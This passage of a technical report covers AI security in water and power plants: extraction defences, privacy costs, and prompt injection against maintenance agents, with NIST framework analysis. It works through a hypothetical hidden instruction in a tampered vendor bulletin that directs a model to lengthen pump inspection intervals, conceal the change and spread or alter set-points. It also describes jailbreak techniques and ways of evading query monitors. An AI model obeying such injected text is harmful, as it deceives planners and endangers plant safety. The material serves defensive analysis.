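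The cloud service is probably the most exposed to extraction, because it accepts queries by design and may hold data from many plants. CISA prefers pushing data out of the plant, which limits the vendor's access to the control network but still gives the vendor the data. CISA and its partners suggest asking vendors whether a product can run on site without a constant internet connection, and agreeing on where the vendor may store the data and whether it may train on it.

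An intruder using a maintenance portal may be able to read the alarm thresholds directly from the settings page. The joint guidance recommends sending any new remote connection through the plant's existing jump host, an intermediate computer that controls access.

### What the defences cost

In the usual form of differential privacy, the training algorithm caps each record's influence on the model and adds random noise at every step. The guarantee compares the probability of any result with and without the record:

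P(result with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it) + δ

A smaller ε means more privacy, and δ is a very small allowance for failure. Ignoring δ, including the record can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely when ε = 1, and about 22,000 times as likely when ε = 10. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the US Census Bureau used ε = 19.61 for its 2020 release. These are worst-case limits and the real leakage is often smaller, so Vassilev and colleagues also recommend testing it with actual attacks.

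In a separate test, Johansson and colleagues found that the strongest privacy setting cut the detection of single records from 7.12% to 3.26% at a 0.1% false-positive rate, but raised the average forecasting error by 19%. The loss in performance was larger for Trieu and colleagues, whose classifier's accuracy fell from about 72% with very little noise to 60% with the most.

If each record of plant data is one second of readings, differential privacy's guarantee covers only that second, but an attacker is more likely to care about an hour-long outage. The guarantee weakens in proportion to the number of records, so ε = 1 for a second becomes ε = 3,600 for an hour, which is effectively no protection. To hide the outage, an operator would have to treat all of it as one record and add much more noise.

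Vassilev and colleagues report that differential privacy has done badly against property inference. Trieu and colleagues argue that it makes model extraction harder, but with their larger set of queries, the original model's lead over the copy shrank from about 10 percentage points to 2 as they added noise, mostly because the original got worse. They also point out that running a model on encrypted data doesn't prevent extraction, because whoever sent the query still gets the answer. The strongest encryption they tested took about 1,000 times as long as differential privacy.

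Query limits don't reduce the model's accuracy, but they can block legitimate users. This should be a small problem for a plant detector, which may have only one legitimate client that sends readings at fixed intervals. Monitoring for suspicious queries also leaves the model unchanged, but *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) found that its effectiveness varies greatly with the attack and the model's ordinary users.

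Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) show in *FlowGuard* that an attacker can evade per-client monitoring by spreading queries across many clients. An existing monitor caught 84% of the queries in one attack when they came from a single client, but none when they came from 100. Their own filter examines each query by itself and caught 96.5% in both cases, but it also flagged 17% of honest queries. For a detector that receives one query a minute, that would be about 245 wrongly blocked queries a day. They designed the filter for energy systems but tested it only on small photographs, against attackers who invent their queries. An intruder with recordings from the plant could send realistic readings, which such a filter would be much less likely to catch.

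Rounding a water-quality estimate to the nearest 0.1 adds an error of at most 0.05, which may be smaller than the sensor's own error. Reducing a detector's score to "alarm" or "no alarm" doesn't change its decisions, but engineers lose the information they need to see a fault developing or to adjust the threshold. Ren and colleagues suggest encrypting the confidence scores or making them coarser. A plant could do both by keeping the full scores encrypted for its own engineers and sending only the alarms to outside services.

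## Prompt injection against language models and agents linked to plant systems

An attacker may need only a few ordinary sentences, placed in text that a language model processes, to make the model act against its operator's intent. By contrast, attacking an anomaly detector, which takes in numbers, usually requires measurements, queries or mathematics.

### Why instructions and data get mixed up

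A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it calculates how probable every possible next token is, given everything in its input so far:

P(next token | system prompt + user's request + documents + text written so far)

The application joins the developer's system prompt, the user's request and the documents it fetches into one sequence for the model to process. Special markers show where each part starts, but the model has learned only from examples how much weight to give them. Nothing in its design forces it to treat the text after a certain marker as data rather than instructions.

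Databases once had a similar problem, when attackers typed commands into web forms and poorly written websites passed them to the database, which ran them. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the user's text separately, so that the database never runs the text. Language models don't have this separation. Developers can train a model to give the system prompt priority over documents, which makes it less likely to follow injected instructions but doesn't rule it out.

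Separating instructions from data is harder in maintenance work because the documents consist largely of instructions. A work order should contain lines such as "Close the inlet valve before removing the cover," and a filter that deleted every instruction from a vendor's manual would delete the procedure too. The model therefore has to distinguish instructions that belong to the job from those that don't, and an attacker can write an instruction that appears to belong.

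### Direct and indirect injection

In direct injection (.018 in the 2025 taxonomy), the attacker is the user. For example, a contractor with an account on a control-room assistant might try to get it to reveal network drawings. Vassilev and colleagues list many methods, including role-play, encoded text, less common languages and a series of harmless-looking messages that gradually lead to the forbidden request. The contractor can also automate the attack by using one model to write the prompts and another to evaluate the responses.

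The taxonomy distinguishes direct injection from jailbreaking, which gets around restrictions on what a model may produce. Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk* explains that the company merged the two in its own taxonomy because researchers found the distinction hard to apply. A plant operator can also ignore the distinction with little loss.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, lists among attackers' goals the use of an agent's privileges to take actions that the attacker couldn't take directly. If the assistant can open only the files that the contractor can already open, the contractor gains nothing by tricking it into opening one.

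That protection doesn't work against indirect injection (.015), in which a third party writes the malicious text and an honest user's assistant reads it. The attacker then acts with that user's permissions. The text can arrive in a manual, a customer's repair ticket or a log. If someone types an instruction into the username box of a login page, the failed login may go into a log that an assistant later summarises. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) says that outsiders who can only alter such material are the most constrained kind of attacker, but a highly realistic one.

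### A tampered vendor bulletin

Suppose a water utility runs a maintenance assistant on its business network, at Purdue level 4. Planners ask it to draft work orders, and it searches a library of manuals and vendor bulletins for the details. One bulletin calls for an inspection of a pump's bearings every six months. An attacker breaks into the vendor's website and replaces the bulletin with a copy that includes an instruction, in white type on a white background, for any language model to use an interval of 24 months and not mention the change. The utility's library downloads the new copy automatically.

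A planner then asks for the pump's next work order. The assistant finds the bulletin, and the software extracts its text, including the white line, and adds it to the model's input. If the model follows the instruction in that line, it drafts an order without the inspection. The draft looks normal because it cites a real vendor bulletin.

The attacker could also leave out the hidden line and change "6" to "24" in the visible text. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* lists this separately, as malicious data injection. Vassilev and colleagues discuss poisoned document libraries under indirect injection, so under the 2025 edition both versions would probably be classified as .015. They need different defences, though, because a scanner that looks for suspicious instructions would find nothing in the second version, and a person reading the bulletin would be fooled too. The utility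 would have to compare the number with an earlier bulletin or ask the vendor.

How much harm follows depends on what the assistant may do.

If the model can only advise, the planner has to copy its draft into the maintenance system. A planner who knows the pump may remember the six-month inspections and ask what happened to them. The attack works only if the planner doesn't notice, and it has to succeed again with each new order.

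If the assistant can write to the ticket system, it can file the order itself, and it might also update all 40 pumps of the same type overnight. Technicians would have little reason to question a ticket in the usual format. The hidden line could also contain an instruction to copy it into every ticket, where other assistants would read it. Vassilev and colleagues describe a self-spreading attack of this kind that uses email. They also describe an attack that replaces letters with lookalikes from another alphabet. With such a replacement, a pump's tag could look correct on the screen but match nothing in the database.

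If the assistant can send set-points, the attacker no longer needs to mislead a planner or a technician. The attacker could use a different hidden line to make the assistant raise the pump's pressure, and the controller would start acting on the new set-point in its next cycle. Only the controller's limits, the safety instrumented system or an operator who happened to be watching could then stop the change. A level 4 assistant should have no route to the controller, but a utility could create one by connecting the assistant to the control system for convenience.

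### Agents in the 2025 edition and the 2026 draft

The 2025 edition describes an agent as a loop in which software prompts a model, runs the function the model chooses, puts the result into the next prompt and repeats. The version of the maintenance assistant that files tickets is therefore an agent. Each result is another opportunity for injection, because someone else may have written it.

Vassilev and colleagues treat agents mainly as a new setting for known attacks. Like other systems built on language models, agents are vulnerable to direct and indirect injection, but their tools add risks such as running an attacker's code or sending data out of the network. The edition has no separate identifiers for agents, so an operator who recorded the bulletin attack as .015 would have to note separately whether the assistant could write to anything.

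NIST's announcement of the November 2026 draft doesn't list the categories in the new agent index, and they may change after the comment period. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a research paper from the same month, divides attacks on agents into its own eight classes. The table applies four of them to a plant. Its examples and matches with NIST's 2025 numbers are illustrations.

| Class in *Agents of Chaos* | Example in a plant | Closest 2025 number |
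|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection and action hijacking | The pump bulletin makes the assistant skip an inspection | .015 |
| Memory and document-library poisoning | The assistant saves a false repair note and relies on it months later | .015 |
| Attacks on tools and the action layer | A vendor's add-on changes its own description after installation and diverts pump data | .039 (compromising connected resources) |
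| Multi-agent attacks | A hijacked maintenance agent sends false orders to a purchasing agent | No separate number |

*Agents of Chaos* assigns each single attack to one class according to the mechanism that determines whether it succeeds, and records the attacker's goal separately. This avoids some of the trouble with the 2025 index, which lists .015 under three different goals. It also helps the utility see where to look after an attack. Deleting the bulletin may be enough after the bulletin attack, but after memory poisoning someone also has to find and delete what the assistant saved.

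### How often hijacking works

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has measured agent hijacking, a type of indirect injection in which an agent takes harmful actions for the attacker. Its *Technical Blog* on this work first appeared on 17 January 2025 and was updated that December. The agents ran on an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was among the best models at resisting such attacks.

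The tests used AgentDojo, a framework from ETH Zurich that gives an agent an ordinary task, such as dealing with email, and puts a malicious task in the data the agent will read. The hijacking succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task. In a simulated office, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks specifically for this model, using some of the office tasks, and tested them on others. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, so the 11% rate was a poor guide to how the model would do against attackers who had studied it.

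Repeated attempts also raised the average success rate across five malicious tasks, from 57% for a single attempt to 80% after 25. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance, at least one of 25 attempts would almost certainly succeed, so some attacks probably nearly always worked eventually while others kept failing. If an attacker's text stays in a vendor bulletin, the attacker gets a new attempt each time the assistant reads it.

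An average success rate can also hide the attacks that matter most. The five tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting a user's largest files and demanding a ransom. CAISI argues that a serious attack deserves attention even if it rarely succeeds. A utility that tests its own assistant should therefore report the success rate of attacks that change a set-point separately from the rate for attacks that produce a misleading note.

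The model in these tests is now more than two years old. About a year after the first results, CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reported on 13 newer frontier models. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents, and they succeeded at least once against every model. One success in thousands of attempts against a model would be enough to produce this result. CAISI's summary gives no success rate for each model, so it doesn't show how far the 81% has fallen.

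It does show that the models differed sharply, and that the more capable ones were not always safer. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models often worked on less resistant ones too, but the reverse was much less common. A utility therefore can't assume that a more capable model will be harder to hijack. An attacker also doesn't need to know which model the utility uses, because an attack developed on the most resistant model available has a fair chance of working on the others.

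None of these experiments took place in a plant. AgentDojo's four settings are office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack, while the competition used coding agents, agents that operate a computer and agents with other tools. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) distinguishes threats that researchers have documented from attacks they have carried out on a working agent. The bulletin attack on a maintenance assistant is plausible, but these experiments don't show how likely it is. Still, the attacks CAISI designed for the simulated office also worked in the other three settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about the utility's system.

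Prompt injection attempts seem to be becoming more common. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) reports that the security company Check Point detected about five times as many indirect injections in May 2026 as in March, and that they approached 1% of the prompts it observed. Better detection could explain part of the rise, and the figures don't measure how many attempts succeeded.

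### Separating trusted from untrusted text

Developers can mark text from outside sources, train the model to give it less authority, or use a second model to look for injected instructions. These measures help, but each can miss an attack. If a detector catches 95% of injections and each attempt is independent, an attacker with 25 attempts has a 72% chance of getting at least one past it (1 − 0.95²⁵). Vassilev and colleagues add that a detector built on a language model may fail on the same inputs as the model it protects. They advise designers to assume that injection can succeed whenever a model reads untrusted material.

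One such design uses two models. The first reads the bulletin but has no tools and can only fill in a form with a pump number and an inspection interval. Ordinary software checks that the pump exists and that the interval is a number. The second model can file tickets but receives only the completed form, so the hidden line never reaches it. The attacker can still get "24" into the form by manipulating the first model or changing the visible text.

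Any fixed set of filters will also need updating. In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, based on the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that supports continuous monitoring and updating of AI security. Staff can update an assistant on the business network fairly often, but updating is much harder for a model inside a controller that the plant can change only during a planned outage.

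### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access its job requires. The maintenance assistant needs to read the document library and create draft tickets, but not to close tickets, email the vendor or have an account on the control network. In a January 2026 request for information (Federal Register, 2026), NIST named least privilege among the measures organisations were already using for agents.

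It's a good defence because it works even when the model obeys the attacker. OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks, ranks the ten main risks for agents by severity and puts tool misuse and access control violations near the top.

An AI assistant's permissions tend to grow. A utility might let the assistant close tickets to save time, and later connect it to the historian so that it can check running hours. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), a vendor, reports that guidance on agents from CISA and international partners treats this "privilege creep" as one of five main categories of risk. A utility needs to review these permissions regularly and remove any the assistant no longer uses.

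### Human approval and overloaded operators

A utility could require a planner to approve every ticket before the assistant files it, but critics object that people with too much to review soon approve everything. If the assistant drafts 200 tickets a day, checking each one against its source for three minutes would take ten hours. Spending ten seconds on each would take 33 minutes, but ten seconds isn't long enough to open the bulletin. If one draft in a thousand is malicious, the planner will see one about every five days, after approving hundreds of good ones.

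These numbers are invented, but it seems right to test the objection against experience in a neighbouring field. Vassilev and colleagues cite research suggesting that software engineers who rely too heavily on AI coding assistants may write less secure code. Those engineers could check the suggestions too.

If the hijacked model writes the summary on the approval screen, it can leave out the skipped inspection, and even a careful planner could unknowingly approve skipping it. SmarterArticles also recounts an April 2025 demonstration in which Invariant Labs built a malicious add-on for AI assistants. After installation, the add-on changed its own description so that the assistant misused a separate WhatsApp tool and sent the user's messages to the attacker. The user had already approved the WhatsApp tool, so the approval step did not prevent the attack.

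Approval works better when people have few decisions to make and can see the evidence. Ordinary software could compare each draft with the utility's equipment records and flag any that lengthen an interval or skip a safety check. If it flags eight a day, a planner could review them in 80 minutes, at ten minutes each. The screen should show the old value, the new value and the source document, without a summary by the model.

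Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) found that the most common proposals in response to NIST's request for information on securing AI agents included human oversight that varies with the risk, monitoring with a way to undo an agent's actions, and fixed rules enforced by ordinary software. A utility can undo an agent's change to a ticket, but not a tank overflow or the wear on a bearing.

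### Fixed limits outside the model

A fixed limit on set-points holds however persuasive the injected text is. Suppose a pump normally runs at 6 bar, and its controller accepts only set-points from 5 to 7 bar and lets them change by at most 0.2 bar an hour. A hijacked assistant could raise the pressure only to 7 bar, and would need five hours to do it, which gives operators time to notice. The limits have to be kept where the assistant can't change them.

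Engineers still have to choose a range in which every setting is safe, because an attacker could keep the pump at 7 bar for weeks. A narrow range may also stop operators from responding to an unusual situation, so they need an override that the assistant can't use.

The same approach works for tickets. The utility could make its maintenance system reject any work order with a longer inspection interval than the one in its equipment records, and let only engineers change those records. The system would then reject the 24-month interval whether it came from the hidden line or from a false number in the visible text.

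## The AI Risk Management Framework and what its measurements can show

An engineer who limits a pump to between 5 and 7 bar has already decided how much risk to accept from whatever sends the pump commands. NIST's adversarial machine learning taxonomy doesn't help with such decisions. The AI RMF covers them but leaves the operator to decide how much risk is acceptable.

### Risk and the seven characteristics

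NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is meant for organisations of every size and sector. It defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences, good or bad, but gives no formula for combining them. Many organisations multiply the two, which can hide important differences. A forecasting error that costs $10,000 every week and one that costs $5.2 million once in ten years both average $520,000 a year, but the rare one might cause a blackout in which people die.

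The probability of an attack is especially hard to estimate. Engineers can calculate a pump's failure rate from years of repair records, but there are hardly any records of attacks on plant models, and attackers choose when to strike. NIST cautions that a risk isn't necessarily high or low just because an organisation can't measure it.

The framework lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. The questions in this table are illustrations for a model that forecasts electricity demand.

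| Characteristic | Rough meaning | Question about a demand forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | It does its intended job and keeps doing it | Is it still accurate in a heatwave? |
| Safe | It doesn't endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions | Could a wrong forecast lead to a blackout? |
| Secure and resilient | It withstands attacks and unexpected events, or degrades safely | What happens if someone falsifies the weather data? |
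| Accountable and transparent | People can find out about the system, and someone answers for it | Which version of the model made yesterday's forecast? |
| Explainable and interpretable | People can understand how it works and what its outputs mean | Why does it expect a peak at 7 pm? |
| Privacy-enhanced | It protects information about people | Could an outsider learn when a customer is away? |
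| Fair, with harmful bias managed | It doesn't treat some groups unjustly | Are forecasts worse, and power cuts more common, in some districts? |

Validity and reliability are the base for the other six characteristics, since a secure model that makes bad forecasts is useless. The framework lists safety separately, although the taxonomy doesn't include it among the attacker's goals. Under "secure and resilient", NIST mentions adversarial examples (the altered inputs used in evasion), data poisoning, and theft of models and training data, but not prompt injection, which was still a new idea in January 2023.

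One piece of the framework's advice is poorly suited to plants. NIST suggests that AI systems may deserve lower initial priority if they interact only with other computers and learn from non-sensitive data, such as data from the physical environment. Most anomaly detectors and many forecasting models fit that description. NIST adds that such systems can still have downstream safety consequences, and elsewhere it gives the highest priority to risks of serious injury or death. A plant operator should apply the rule about injury and death first, because otherwise a chatbot that answers billing questions could get a more thorough review than a model that helps maintain the power supply.

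### A demand forecast in Govern, Map, Measure and Manage

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides risk management into four functions with a total of 72 numbered outcomes, called subcategories. An organisation can choose which outcomes to use. Once it has a governance structure, it can carry out the functions in any order, though most organisations would start with Map.

Suppose a regional grid operator wants to buy a model that forecasts demand for each hour of the next day. Its planners would use the forecasts to decide which power stations to run. They also keep 80 megawatts (MW) of spare generation ready. If demand exceeds the forecast by more than 80 MW, they have to import power at short notice or disconnect customers.

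Govern covers responsibilities and policies for the whole organisation. The operator adds the model to its inventory of AI systems (GOVERN 1.6) and documents who will test it, who can turn it off and whom they report to (GOVERN 2.1). Senior executives take responsibility for decisions about its risks (GOVERN 2.3). Because the model comes from a vendor and uses an outside weather service, the operator also needs a plan in case either one fails (GOVERN 6.2).

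Under Map, the operator describes what the model is for and what could go wrong. The operator also documents its risk tolerance (MAP 1.5), the model's knowledge limits (MAP 2.2) and the consequences of errors (MAP 3.2). For example, a demand forecast that is 100 MW too high wastes fuel, but an equal error in the other direction can leave people without power. MAP 4.1 covers risks from the vendor's software and data, and MAP 5.1 covers the likelihood and magnitude of each possible impact.

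The subcategories don't list any attacks, so at this point the operator has to take the attack categories from the taxonomy and work out how each could affect the forecast. The operator then turns that list into tests under the Measure function.

| Attack | Route identified under Map | Possible test under Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Someone alters past demand data before the vendor trains the model | Train a second model on a protected copy of the data and compare forecasts |
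| Evasion | Someone falsifies the weather data on the day | Find the largest error that testers can cause through the weather feed |
| Model extraction | An electricity trader copies the model through the vendor's online service | See how closely a copy matches after the permitted number of queries |
| Prompt injection | Hidden text in a weather bulletin misleads an assistant that summarises forecasts | Count how often attacks change the summary, and in which direction |

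Under the Measure function, the operator starts with the most significant risks and documents those it can't measure (MEASURE 1.1). It should test the model in conditions similar to those in which the model will run (MEASURE 2.3). People who didn't develop the model should take part in regular assessments (MEASURE 1.3).

Under MEASURE 2.6, the operator has to evaluate the model regularly for the safety risks found under Map and demonstrate that it is safe to deploy. The remaining risk must not exceed the operator's tolerance, and the model must be able to fail safely, "particularly if made to operate beyond its knowledge limits". The safety metrics should reflect reliability, robustness, real-time monitoring and response time to failures. One suitable test for the forecast is to give the model inputs for a week hotter than any in its training data and see whether planners get a warning before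 they rely on the result.

MEASURE 2.7 calls only for the operator to evaluate and document security and resilience, and sets no condition for passing. Suppose testers find that falsifying the weather data can lower the evening forecast by 90 MW, more than the reserve. An operator that documents this has arguably satisfied MEASURE 2.7. But the finding is also a safety risk, and under MEASURE 2.6 the operator can't deploy the model if the risk exceeds its tolerance. In a plant, it makes sense to include every serious security test result in the safety evaluation.

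In the Manage function, the operator acts on the results. It decides whether to go ahead (MANAGE 1.1) and whether to mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept each high-priority risk (MANAGE 1.3). For example, it could raise the reserve to 120 MW or make the vendor liable for some of the losses, although a contract cannot transfer the blackout. It should also consider alternatives without AI (MANAGE 2.1), such as using demand from the same day last week, adjusted for temperature.

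Under MANAGE 2.4, the operator needs working mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with its intended use, and people who know they are responsible for doing so. For the forecast, planners might switch to the simple method based on last week's demand. They need to practise this, because a planner who has relied on the model for five years may no longer know when the simple method goes wrong. Switching off a model that controls equipment directly is harder, because something else must take over within the controller's next cycle.

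As worded, MANAGE 2.4 also depends on someone noticing a problem. If the forecasting model has a backdoor, its output may show nothing inconsistent until the trigger produces a damaging forecast. The operator could have software compare every forecast with the simple method and alert a planner when the two differ by more than, say, 60 MW. This check doesn't require knowing what kind of attack to expect.

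### How much risk to accept

NIST writes that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance". Tolerance depends on the use, the organisation and any legal requirements. Organisations with no established guidelines have to define a reasonable level themselves. NIST takes a firm position only on extreme cases, where significant harm is imminent or already happening, or there is a risk of catastrophe. The organisation should then safely stop development and deployment until it can manage the risk.

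Two grid operators could therefore get the same test results and reach opposite decisions, both consistent with the framework. One might be able to import 200 MW from a neighbouring grid within minutes, while the other serves an island. An error of 90 MW would cost the first operator some money but cause blackouts in parts of the island.

A general framework can reasonably leave risk tolerance open, since no single number could suit a hospital, a bank and a waterworks. But this leaves the hardest decision to the organisation that benefits from the model, while its customers bear much of the harm. NIST acknowledges that the framework may not be readily applicable where people can't yet specify a tolerance. Small organisations may also face different difficulties from large ones. For example, a rural water utility with four employees is unlikely to have anyone who can turn "low risk of overdosing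 chlorine" into a number and test a model against it.

In October, NIST released a draft on managing technology risks as part of an organisation's overall risks. It would have organisations express risks from OT and AI in financial, mission and reputational terms, so that executives can compare them with other risks. This could help executives decide between spending money on a forecasting model and on repairing a roof. Deaths among the public don't fit neatly into any of those terms, so a plant would probably still need a separate safety limit that no saving can offset.

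### A profile for critical infrastructure

A profile adapts the AI RMF to a particular setting. On 7 April 2026, Sheh and Stanley (2026), in *Concept Note*, announced that NIST would develop one for critical infrastructure. It is meant to guide operators towards suitable practices and help them communicate their requirements to developers and suppliers. (A separate draft, the Cyber AI Profile, deals with cybersecurity.) The note gives eight examples of AI systems and features that could make them more trustworthy:

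| Example system | Features |
|---|---|
| Agents that respond to cyber incidents | Tested and verified guardrails |
| Plant monitoring | Protection against adversarial input; checks for conditions outside the range in which engineers verified it |
| Diagnostic assistants | Deterministic behaviour; reasons that an auditor can trace; a list of the AI's components |
| Models that predict and maintain system stability | A combination of neural networks, symbolic rules and physics, with verifiable performance guarantees |
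| Robots and vehicles | Several kinds of sensor; redundant safety systems; deterministic fail-safe controllers |
| Digital twins (live simulations) of data centres | Continued operation in emergencies without overloading local utilities |
| Optimisation systems | Graceful degradation, with alerts to human supervisors |
| Compliance and risk monitors | Transparent explanations; a human in the loop |

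Sheh and Stanley also list stringent requirements that the profile should address, including deterministic behaviour, which means that the same input always gives the same output. Many trained forecasting models already behave this way. Determinism makes a system easier to test, but it doesn't make the output correct. It also helps an attacker who has a copy of the model, because a false reading that causes an error in the copy will cause the same error in the original every time.

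Graceful degradation means that a system gets worse gradually and visibly when conditions deteriorate. If the demand forecast loses its weather feed, it might continue with a wider margin of error and display the reason to planners. A fail-safe system goes to a safe state when it can't continue, which for a boiler usually means turning off the burner. A grid has no equivalent safe state, because cutting the power can also kill people. Its operator therefore has to decide in advance which fallback does the least harm.

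Sheh and Stanley place special emphasis on adversarial robustness, the ability to keep working under deliberate attack. They call for it at every stage of the life cycle, which would include the vendor's training data as well as the finished model. The note doesn't specify how to measure it or how much is enough.

The profile could be most useful in making terms consistent. NIST plans to align definitions across AI and infrastructure, which could reconcile the two meanings of "availability". NIST also intends to address old equipment, widely scattered sites and limited resources, which the general framework barely covers.

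No draft of the profile seems to have followed. NIST's *Concept Note* web page invites people to join a mailing list and a discussion group. When NIST updated its AI programme page on 30 September, it mentioned neither a draft profile nor a revised framework.

NIST is also still revising AI RMF 1.0, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page, which gives no date. *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026), a guide for compliance staff, states that the White House ordered the revision in its July 2025 AI Action Plan. According to the guide, NIST will probably remove certain language but keep the four functions. Under NIST's numbering rules, a minor revision would be version 1.1 and a major one 2.0. Operators who use numbers such as MEASURE 2.6 in their procedures should therefore record that they come from version 1.0.

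### Accuracy and robustness

NIST notes that accuracy, the closeness of a model's outputs to the true values, can conflict with robustness, the ability to maintain performance in a variety of circumstances. Those circumstances include both unusual weather and attacks, so a vendor may advertise a forecast as "robust" after testing it only in unusual weather.

A simplified version of the demand forecast shows where the tension comes from. Suppose the forecast is a weighted average of two estimates:

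forecast = w × A + (1 − w) × B

Estimate A uses data from the outside weather service and has a typical error of 10 MW. Estimate B uses only the operator's own well-protected meters and has a typical error of 30 MW. If the two errors are independent, the typical error of the forecast is

√(w² × 10² + (1 − w)² × 30²)

Now suppose an attacker can falsify the weather data and lower estimate A by 100 MW.

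| Weight w on estimate A | Typical error without an attack | Fall in the forecast under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.5 MW | 90 MW |
| 0.5 | 15.8 MW | 50 MW |
| 0 | 30 MW | 0 MW |

A training algorithm that optimizes only for accuracy on past data will set the weight close to 0.9, because it doesn't account for the possibility that someone might falsify the weather data. This weight allows the attack to overwhelm the 80 MW reserve. With a weight of 0.5, the attack leaves 30 MW of the reserve for ordinary errors, which is enough about 97% of the time if the errors follow a bell curve. But the operator then has larger errors every day, even when nobody attacks.

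A weight of 0.9 may be better if an attack is very unlikely and imports are cheap, but 0.5 is probably better on the island. The tests under Measure can show the size of the trade-off, but choosing between the two weights also requires a risk tolerance.

The trade-off isn't always this severe. Zhang's defence for traffic forecasts barely reduced accuracy. It added information about each sensor, while the weighted average can only change the weight given to each of its two estimates. Operators should therefore ask for a model's accuracy both with and without an attack, and be wary of a vendor who gives only one figure.

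### Why passing a test says little about security

Engineers can learn a lot from random tests when failures are also random. If a model passes all 3,000 tests drawn from ordinary operating conditions, engineers can be about 95% confident that it fails in fewer than one case in 1,000. The calculation assumes that future cases will resemble the tests.

An attacker breaks that assumption by looking for the cases that fail. If one set of weather readings in a billion causes a disastrous forecast, ordinary weather will almost certainly never produce it, and random tests will almost certainly miss it. An attacker who finds that set can use it tomorrow. The relevant quantity is therefore the most harm any available attack can cause, not the average over a list of attacks:

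worst harm found in tests ≤ worst harm possible

A test can prove that a model is insecure by finding one successful attack. If every attack fails, the test shows only that the model withstood the attacks it included.

Fixed lists of attacks are particularly misleading because developers often know what is on them. They can train a model to recognise those attacks and leave it weak against slightly different ones. In CAISI's agent-hijacking tests and the plant experiments by Pasikhani and colleagues, defences looked much weaker once the attacker adapted to them.

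A better test gives skilled people time to attack the complete system, including its defences, and lets them change their methods when they fail. The test report should describe what they knew, what they could access and how long they tried. A finding that three people with full access to the model made no successful attack in two weeks would not prove that the system is secure, but it would be much more informative to an operator than a score of 98% on a public benchmark.

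The AI RMF lists several other problems with measurement. Metrics can oversimplify, and people can game them. A vendor may not reveal how it measured risk, or may use different measures from the operator's. Laboratory results may not hold in real use. This last problem is hard to fix at a plant, because operators can't let testers push a working chlorine system to its limits. Testbeds and simulations are the usual substitutes, but Blakely's results suggest that detectors can look much better in a simulation than at a real facility.

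NIST is also developing a method for designing tests. *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), a notice from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), describes an August draft called the TEVV-Athlon Framework, where TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The framework's four stages help an organisation build evaluations around its own objectives instead of using one standard test. NIST (2026) took comments until 6 October and asked, among other things, which kinds of testing the draft doesn't adequately address.

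### A mathematical proof about guardrails

Better tests don't settle whether developers could eventually find and fix every weakness. Vassilev (2025) argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that they cannot do so for language models. Vassilev works at NIST and is first author on the 2025 taxonomy. *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the article in May 2026, and NIST announced it in June.

The proof concerns guardrails, the rules and filters that decide which prompts a system accepts. It starts with an idealised system that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. The owner's policy forbids infinitely many prompts, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by putting a harmless sentence about the weather in front of it.

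Vassilev represents the guardrails as a checker. The checker receives a statement T and a possible proof p, and returns 1 only if T is true and p proves it. The main theorem is that every checker has a blind spot:

for any checker C there is a true statement T such that C(T, p) ≠ 1 for every p

The argument adapts a 1974 version of Gödel's theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. It uses the statement "every program that outputs prompt x is more than a million bits long". Only finitely many programs are a million bits or shorter, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, the statement must be true of some of them.

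A short program could go through all the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and output the first prompt for which the checker confirms the statement. Writing the number one million in this program takes about 20 bits, so if the rest takes 10,000 bits, the whole program is about 10,020 bits long. If the checker ever confirmed the statement, a program of about that length would output a prompt that supposedly needs more than a million bits, which is a contradiction. The checker therefore never confirms the statement for any prompt, although it is true of infinitely many.

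Real systems have a context window, which limits the length of a prompt, but the windows are so large that nobody could test every prompt that fits. Vassilev gives a second theorem for these systems, assuming that the policy has far fewer rules than there are possible prompts. This theorem is weaker than the first because, in one of the two cases in its proof, the statement that the checker fails to confirm is false, so a good checker should not confirm it.

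NIST concludes that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt. Adding a rule may stop a known attack, but the theorem still applies to the larger set. The proof doesn't show how to find a successful prompt, how many there are or how long a search would take, so defenders can still make the search harder. Vassilev recommends constant work by red teams (people who attack a system to improve it), frequent updates against the prompts they find, and preparations to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make a new attack require more resources than attackers have.

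This conclusion doesn't follow from the theorem. The statement that the checker can't confirm is about the length of computer programs, not about whether a prompt is harmful. An assistant could accept only 20 fixed, harmless phrases and reject everything else. The theorem would still apply to its checker, which couldn't confirm the statement about program length either, but the assistant would reject every forbidden prompt.

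NIST's conclusion also depends on the premise that no simple rule can separate harmful free text from harmless text. Vassilev supports this with examples. A request to show how people break the encryption used by banks could come from a historian, a student or a thief. Attackers also hide requests in poems, role-play, pictures made of keyboard characters and extreme politeness. In a plant, a filter can't tell from the words alone whether "bypass the low-flow trip for tonight's test" is a normal request or a dangerous one, because that depends on whether there is a test tonight.

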